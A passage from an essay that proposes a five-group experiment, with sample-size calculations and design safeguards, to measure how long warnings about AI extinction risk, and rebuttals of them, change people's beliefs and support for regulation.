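Warnings about AI can also cover a period short enough for people to check them later, unlike a forecast of the climate in 2100. Amodei's warning about rogue agents, for example, was about the 6 to 12 months after September 2026, so by the autumn of 2027 anyone who remembers it will be able to compare it with what happened. If nothing has gone wrong by then, some people will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even though Amodei was describing what AI might become able to do. A warning with a date may therefore hold people's attention better at first but lose its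 effect sooner, though nobody has tested this.

### A study that could measure it

Researchers could get most of the missing evidence from one experiment with five groups. Participants would first answer questions about AI, mixed with questions on other subjects to make the purpose less obvious. They would read one article a week later and another a week after that. Four weeks after the second article, they would answer the questions again.

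| Group | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral | Neutral |
| Single warning | Warning | Neutral |
| Repeated warning | Warning | New article with the same warning |
| Rebutted warning | Warning | Rebuttal |
| Rebuttal only | Neutral | Rebuttal |

The warning could be a 400-word article on how AI might cause human extinction, since the existing experiment with articles was mostly about more familiar harms. The rebuttal should be a column by an AI researcher that disputes the warning's main claims. The neutral articles would be about uses of AI unrelated to its dangers.

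Comparing the single warning with the control group would show how much of the effect lasts five weeks, and comparing it with the repeated and rebutted warnings would show what a second article adds or takes away. The rebuttal-only group is included because, in the climate experiment, a rebuttal had twice as large a negative effect on people who had just heard the original claim. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether the rebuttal had undone the warning's effect or had made everyone less worried about AI.

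The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. A reasonable choice is 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers removes about half of the variation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, each group then needs

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1-0.7^2)}{0.1^2}\approx 800$$

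people who finish the study. If 60 percent finish, the researchers have to recruit about 1,330 per group, or nearly 6,700 in all. That is fewer than the 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

Such a study could easily detect 40 percent of a large change in beliefs. The risk article's effect in 2024 was about 0.5 standard deviations, so 40 percent of it would be 0.2. If only 14 percent remained, the effect would be about 0.07, and the study would need roughly twice as many people. A lasting change in support for regulation would be even harder to detect. Support rose by about 0.12 standard deviations in 2024, and detecting 40 percent of that would take around 3,500 finishers per group. The test of whether a rebuttal works differently on people who have read the warning is also less precise than the other comparisons. With 800 finishers per group, it could reliably detect only a difference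 of about 0.14 standard deviations or more.

Researchers also need to know how large the effect was at the start to calculate what share of it survives. But asking people for their views right after they read an article may help them remember it, or make them feel bound to repeat their answer later. The researchers could survey a random half of each group immediately and everyone at the end. Three of the five groups read the same warning in the first week, so half of the participants would be enough for a precise estimate. Comparing the two halves at the end would show whether answering early had made the effect last longer.

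At the end, the researchers could ask everyone to sign a real petition. If about a quarter signed, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of 6 percentage points between two groups, which would be a large effect for an article people read more than a month earlier.

Dropout could bias the results if the warning makes people less likely to return for the follow-up survey. The researchers should therefore invite everyone back, including people who skimmed the articles, and check whether the people who returned from each group had given similar answers to those from the other groups in the first survey.

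They should also recruit people in weekly batches over several months, with all five groups in every batch. Some batches would then have a major AI incident between the warning and the final questions, and others would not. If the warning's effect lasted longer in the batches with an incident, that would be evidence that incidents reinforce it. If the gap between the warned groups and the control group closed because the control group had become more worried, the incident would have had the same effect as the warning.
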